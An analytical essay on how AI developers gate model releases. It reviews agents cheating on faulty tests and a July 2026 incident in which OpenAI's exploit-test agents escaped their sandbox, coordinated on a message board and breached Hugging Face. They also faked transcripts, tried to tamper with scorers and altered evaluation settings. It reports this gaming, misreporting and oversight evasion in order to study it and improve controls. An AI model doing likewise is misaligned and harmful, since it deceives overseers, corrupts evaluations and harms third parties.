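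An agent that can't edit a faulty test and doesn't cheat must either fail the task or ask for help, and both take up someone's time. Suppose a company's agents attempt 200 tasks a week and 6% have a faulty test, about the share in *EvilGenie*. If the agents ask for help on all 12 of those, and needlessly on 5% of the other 188, a person receives about 21 requests. At ten minutes each, that is three and a half hours a week. The waiting may be a bigger problem, since a busy evaluation team can take days to respond. Letting agents propose corrections to tests, with evidence attached, would shorten the work without letting them approve any changes.

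Reviewers can also reject good work. Hu and colleagues used separate models to accept or reject each submission. The models blocked most cheats, but even those that let almost none through rejected some genuine solutions. Most of the models accepted more cheats when told that the submission had passed the weak evaluator. A reviewer is therefore more useful if it judges the submission before seeing the test result.

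### Would better training make the limits unnecessary?

If training can reduce cheating to 0.8%, a company might reasonably ask why it needs hidden tests and extra stops. These controls are a real burden, and the best current agents cheat far less than weaker agents. Short instructions reduce cheating further, sometimes without reducing honest performance.

Better training can't replace access controls where the training happens. Checking whether the training worked requires tests that the agent can't alter or fit its code to. Hu and colleagues' models, for example, looked successful on the weak evaluator. Good training also depends on such limits, because a shortcut that earns no reward during training is much less likely to become a habit.

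A low measured rate of cheating may not carry over to new work. Gabor and colleagues saw cheating fall over time among Anthropic's reasoning models, but warned that it might have shifted to tasks harder than those in their fixed set. Companies also change models often, and the next model's cheating rate may be closer to 62.8% than to 0.8%.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, even if they cheat no more often. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents resulted from an attempt to deceive a test's scorer, according to Faisal.

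If better training means an agent rarely cheats, a company has good reason to start by relaxing the limits that most hinder honest work. It could show the agent most of the tests, let it retry freely and keep a modest hidden set for the release gate. Read-only access to the tests is still worth keeping, because in ImpossibleBench it reduced honest performance little or not at all. An agent that never tampers with tests loses only the ability to correct a wrong one immediately. Companies also don't let human developers set the pass mark for their own work, even though most are honest.

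## Evaluation settings and release criteria at AI developers

An AI developer puts a new model through two kinds of gate. One depends on technical evaluation settings: the test datasets, the scorers, and the permissions of the sandbox (the isolated environment where the model works during a test). In the other, people judge whether the model meets written release criteria, which describe the risks that require the company to add safeguards or hold a model back.

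Written criteria rarely contain a number like 95%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model as reaching the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence from evaluations is enough.

Tests of dangerous abilities also reverse the usual incentive. In the 500-case gate a high score lets the model through, but on a hacking test it leads to more safeguards and perhaps a delay, so a developer in a hurry would prefer a low score. An agent that cheats to get a high score makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

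### What OpenAI was testing in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved in what followed ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

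The sandbox was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But agents sometimes need extra software, so OpenAI let them use shared credentials to fetch it from Artifactory, a package store on its research network. The store didn't keep different users' activity separate. As early as May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another there, which their access to packages let them do without exploiting a security flaw.

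Agents later exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main week of the incident. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, wrote it. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code and data.

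Many of these agents had tasks that they probably couldn't solve honestly. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among these 198. ExploitGym seems to have accidentally included impossible tasks, which ImpossibleBench did deliberately.

METR adds that the benchmark's creators think 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count. If the same share applies to the tasks, at least 269 are impossible to solve as intended, so models must have "solved" about 70 of them another way. The creators' estimate may be too high, but if it is right, some of the passes in OpenAI's records are false.

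The choice of tasks can decide the verdict here, as it can in the 500-case gate. Suppose a company adds safeguards when a model scores at least 50%, and a model honestly solves 350 of the 898 tasks, or 39%. If it also cheats on the 198 faulty tasks, which it had not solved, it scores 61%. If the company deletes those 198 tasks, the model scores exactly 50% without cheating. Someone who wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore have a reason to leave the faulty tasks in.

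### A wrong belief about the scorer

Within hours of setting up their main message board in July, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but did not because of what they had read in the ExploitGym paper. They believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts (the records of their actions) and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw.

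As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check. The scorer was therefore weaker than the agents thought, and less cautious agents would easily have gotten false passes. OpenAI might then have overestimated its models' hacking ability, with no break-in to draw attention to the mistake.

The agents' mistake also led them to look for information. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The difference matters for gate design because moving the answer keys somewhere safer won't deter an agent that wants to understand the scorer. METR's account is probably more reliable on the agents' motives that week, since it is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning. OpenAI's report covers a longer period, and different agents may have wanted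 different things.

One agent on the board took charge of much of the work and assigned others to three lines of attack:

- replacing the program under test with a version that was easier to break;
- altering the transcripts and logs;
- tampering with the grading process itself.

The agents built easier versions of many of the programs. OpenAI confirmed that the agents put a substitute in the package store under the name of a trusted test image, but found no evidence that any test ran it. By 13 July, when METR's evidence ends, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

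Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. This undermines the common practice of estimating risk by measuring how often one agent cheats and treating every run as independent. An agent's failed attempt to cheat a scorer normally achieves nothing, but here hundreds of other agents could read about it on the message board and learn what to try next.

### Falsified transcripts

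The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. Every case it saw was a small, obvious test of the technique. It found no transcript in which an agent had faked a whole solution, though its searches could have missed subtler falsification.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is difficult to reconcile with METR's statement, because METR found false outputs in OpenAI's own transcripts. The system may have accurately recorded false output from the agent's computer, and nobody altered the logs afterward. A tamper-evident log would not have helped in that case, because it protects entries only after they arrive. A developer needs a second record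 from outside the machine that the agent can control.

The damage was limited because the steps an agent took to set up the deception stayed visible in its transcript, and because the agents did little to disguise their written reasoning, which often stated that they wanted to trick the automated scorer. A monitor that read this reasoning could have caught them, but OpenAI wasn't running one on this model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

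### The changed settings of 19 July

Six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI treats this activity as separate because it played no part in the attack.

The August report describes two events on 19 July. In one, agents used a publicly known flaw to take control of the machine hosting their sandbox, then moved to connected systems. In the other, agents running on a different internal model found access keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to regain administrator rights, then created connections that may have exposed part of the research system to the internet. Shepparton News reported that the activity targeted the automated systems that evaluate models but did not affect the records those systems reviewed.

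The August report's section on these events does not mention changes to evaluation settings. According to a later account by OpenAI, quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

This is the incident's clearest case of a party under test altering its own gate configuration. On the message board, agents had tried to guess how a scorer worked, but these five could read grading code and edit settings. A company in this position has to find every evaluation that ran under the altered settings, using the configuration hashes if it logged them, and rerun it. It also has to look for keys that intruders left behind, because the agents in the second event relied on old ones.

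### Warnings that staff saw

OpenAI's staff and security tools picked up several signs of trouble before 19 July.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages through the package store in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
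| 4–5 July | The package store failed under heavy use, and responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had administrator access | Staff rebuilt the store and removed the shared credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs and found that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the break-in |

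The 27 June alert looks like the best missed opportunity. The responders had found the right evaluation and the message board, and stopping a test run would not have harmed any customers. But they seem to have treated the activity as an ordinary part of a hacking test, an understandable mistake when the agents are supposed to hack. OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

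OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Detection worked reasonably well on 27 June, but the company had no rule for which discoveries must stop a test or who has the authority to stop it.

### What OpenAI changed

The August report sets out a plan for security, monitoring, training and incident response. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines, with separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls that prevent a test workload from changing its own network limits, which applies read-only configuration to the sandbox.

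The response rules address the failure of 27 June more directly. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also writing down which behaviours require escalation and who decides when to stop or restart a run. The plan does not specify who may edit a dataset or scorer, although agents changed evaluation settings.

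Constantin reports that one new monitoring system, which checks every token (a small piece of text) that a model processes, adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol.

OpenAI has tested its monitoring system on a recording of the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying this incident, so the system should be good at recognising it.

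In a new breach on 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's own account, adds that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also describes a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. The response was much faster than in July, but the network barrier had failed again.

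### The limits of METR's investigation

OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting outside reviewers, but it decided what they would examine. METR and Redwood agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed dates from 7 July onwards. The earlier incidents in training, the events of 19 July, OpenAI's own investigation and its corrective plan were out of scope. METR's report therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the changed settings.

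The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that nothing important to the conclusions was removed, except where noted in the report. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that its drafting decisions were influenced by wanting companies to remain willing to share such information.

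The transcripts were so long that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the case shows the problem with asking a model to review its own work. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the model's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

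OpenAI supplied much more data when METR pointed out gaps. METR believes that the agents in its final set of transcripts produced well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity, although the transcripts record only a little over 90% of it because many are incomplete. METR's findings are strong evidence about what the agents did that week and why, but they provide little evidence about how well OpenAI's controls worked before or since.

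### Who may change the written criteria

The July incident happened during testing, before anyone had to make a release decision. The large developers have written frameworks for that decision. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

The table shows the rules in versions from the first half of 2025. Google DeepMind published a new version in September 2025 and Anthropic did so in February 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. The older rules still matter because they governed how the next versions came about.

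| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides about a model | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leaders appoint | Staff and outside experts | Staff who prepare the safety case |
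| Who can overrule | The board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision in advance, but the policy gives them no explicit veto | No separate body named |
| Who approves a change to the criteria | The same leaders, after the advisory group's recommendation | The board, after consulting the trust | No specific body named |

Anthropic's rule separates duties best. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who apply the policy, can propose a change but can't approve it alone. Anthropic says the members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. However, the policy only requires the board to consult the trust, and the board has good reason to care about Anthropic's revenue.

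At OpenAI, the leaders who decide whether a model meets the criteria also set them, unless the board intervenes. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it has to acknowledge this publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Requiring the board's approval as a second approver did not prevent a major change to Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions committed the company to hold back a model if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In the February 2026 version, the company dropped that unconditional commitment, partly on the grounds, which may be sensible, that a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals continued.

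Some of the remaining thresholds depend heavily on judgement. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the company may soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Reasonable people could disagree for months about whether progress had accelerated dramatically.

A framework also depends on the staff who carry out the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company could considerably weaken a release gate by reorganising the team that carries out its assessments, without amending its framework.

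### What the law requires when criteria change

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

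The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. A company that signs must record how and why it changed its framework, with a version number and a date. It must also give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming the change, though the public may see only a summary.

Like an audit log, both sets of rules make a change visible. They also require the company to explain it, but neither gives an outsider the right to approve it first. SB 53 seems to let a company lower a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter on this point because it committed the company to publishing each new version before it took effect.

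Mandatory explanations still have some effect. Employees, journalists and rival companies can compare the new text with the old one, and a company may hesitate to write down a bad reason. But the explanations come too late if the model has already caused irreversible harm.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it after internal safety tests. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

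The gate worked in this case because the company accepted a failed result even though it had a release planned and strong competitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, acknowledges that the company's stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Much less is public about how the decision was made. Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group would make a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. Jain explained the decision, but that doesn't establish who made it or whether the leaders followed a recommendation or overruled one. The framework's main thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, while GPT-6.1 Astra failed on alignment, so the company seems to have applied a standard whose pass mark outsiders can't check.

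OpenAI's next release, in November, was GPT-6.2 Astra. The company's published assessment, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. The quoted passages compare it with GPT-6 Astra, which had already passed, and not with the shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but without the pass mark and both models' results, an outsider can't rule out that OpenAI lowered the standard.

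GPT-6.2 Astra also met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, so reaching even the highest threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, which the company also judges for itself.

### Should a company set its own pass mark?

Critics can object that a developer that writes, applies and amends its own release criteria has no separation of duties. Clark and Wilson barred anyone who certifies a transaction from executing it, and a software team wouldn't let Ana choose the threshold for her own model. A developer's leaders have far more at stake in a release than Ana does. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complains in The Indian Express that the company can run thousands of agents with no oversight, requirements or licence. His complaint overlooks SB 53, but he is right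 that no outside body has to approve a change to the criteria.

The developers' best reply is that knowledge changes quickly and criteria have to keep up. OpenAI wrote most of its framework in December 2023, according to Constantin, and says it no longer fits the systems the company is building. The July incident supports this, because a framework focused on release does little about agents that cause harm during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI expects the paper's guidelines to evolve. An outside regulator with fixed rules might have taken years to add that requirement. Outsiders also know less about the models, and METR needed OpenAI's data and staff to understand the incident.

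This is a good argument for changing the criteria often, but a much weaker one for letting the same people propose a change, approve it and benefit from it. The evaluation team in the 500-case example also has to correct its tests and thresholds, and it does so with an approver who has no release waiting.

OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework after concluding that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, which resembles revising a pass mark after seeing the score. To its credit, OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that Astra met the threshold, when it could have redefined the threshold to exclude it. OpenAI's leaders shouldn't be the only people to judge whether the requirements for a Critical model are as strict under the new framework as they were under the old one.

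One compromise would let a company tighten its criteria immediately but require outside approval to loosen them. Developers would keep most of the speed they want, since urgent changes after an incident usually add restrictions. The rule would be harder to apply to a whole framework than to a single numeric threshold, because a rewritten framework may be stricter about training but more lenient about release. The approver would have to judge the whole document, and would need technical knowledge and independence from the company.

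Public bodies are the obvious candidates to approve changes to a developer's release framework. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release. Until such a body has the power to approve changes, a developer could at least apply the old and new versions of its framework to its last few models, including any it had shelved, and publish both sets of results. Readers could then see whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed under the new version and, if so, ask why.
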